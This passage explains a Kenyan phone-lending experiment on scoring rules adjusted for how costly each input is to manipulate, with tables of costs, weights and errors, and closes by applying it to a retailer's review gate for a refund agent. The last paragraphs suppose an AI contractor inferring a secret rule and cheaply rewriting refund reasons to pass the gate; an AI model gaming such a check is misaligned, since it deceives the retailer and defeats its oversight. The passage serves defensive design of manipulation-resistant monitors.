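Björkegren and colleagues tested the approach on real people. They built a smartphone app like those of Kenyan lenders, which base loan decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. They and the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 people. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not the content of those calls and texts.

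Each week the app gave every participant a randomly chosen "challenge". In some weeks, participants didn't have to do anything, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received. The size of the response to these payments gave the cost k of changing each behaviour.

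In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or one adjusted for the measured costs. They also varied whether participants saw the rule or only the characteristic it was meant to detect.

The table lists four behaviours, with the measured cost of each and its weight in the two rules for guessing income. The third column is the change the model predicts if the app pays one cent per action. Weights are in cents per action, and a negative weight means the rule paid less for each action.

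| Behaviour in a week | Cost (k) | Extra actions for one cent each | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjusted rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, but the weight on calls by only an eighth. People generally found it harder to change incoming communication than outgoing, and harder to change the variation in a behaviour than its total. People at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

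Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. These are the results for all the characteristics together:

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its error 23 per cent larger (standard error 5.9 points). The disclosed adjusted rule had an error 9.3 per cent larger than the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points), so the adjustment removed 59 per cent of the increase caused by disclosure. Given these standard errors, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage over the standard rule when both were disclosed was within the margin of error.

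The adjusted rule was only slightly less accurate than the standard rule. On data from the weeks without incentives, its expected error was $3.74, about 2 per cent higher than the standard rule's $3.66.

In this experiment, the secret standard rule was more accurate than either disclosed rule, including the adjusted one. Participants who could not see the rule often guessed wrong. When the app rewarded them for seeming to have a high income, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could be due to chance. Across all the characteristics, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4 per cent when it was disclosed.

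But participants learned their payment only once a week, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge after showing them a rule for the same characteristic. A refund contractor sees hundreds of decisions a day and can compare them. Since the adjusted rule did no worse than the standard one when the rules were secret, a retailer can use it without publishing it and lose less than with the standard rule if the contractor works it out.

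The experiment also differs from an agent's review gate in that the app's payments generally rose smoothly with the score, whereas a gate either holds an action or lets it through. Phone data explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. How hard each input is to change will also be different for an agent, which can rewrite the reason for a refund with almost no effort but can't alter a courier's delivery record.

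A retailer may not be able to run an experiment this large, so it matters how precisely it must measure the costs. In the 2026 online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, surveys about hypothetical payments implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment had found them 14 times as hard. The model still predicted that an income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. The survey-based rule for intelligence brought no improvement.

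The retailer could therefore start with rough ratings based on who produces each input, giving the contractor's own descriptions a low k and the courier's records a high k. A payment company with many contractors could then measure k as the Kenyan study did, by raising the weight of one input for a randomly chosen half of the contractors and recording how much that input changes.
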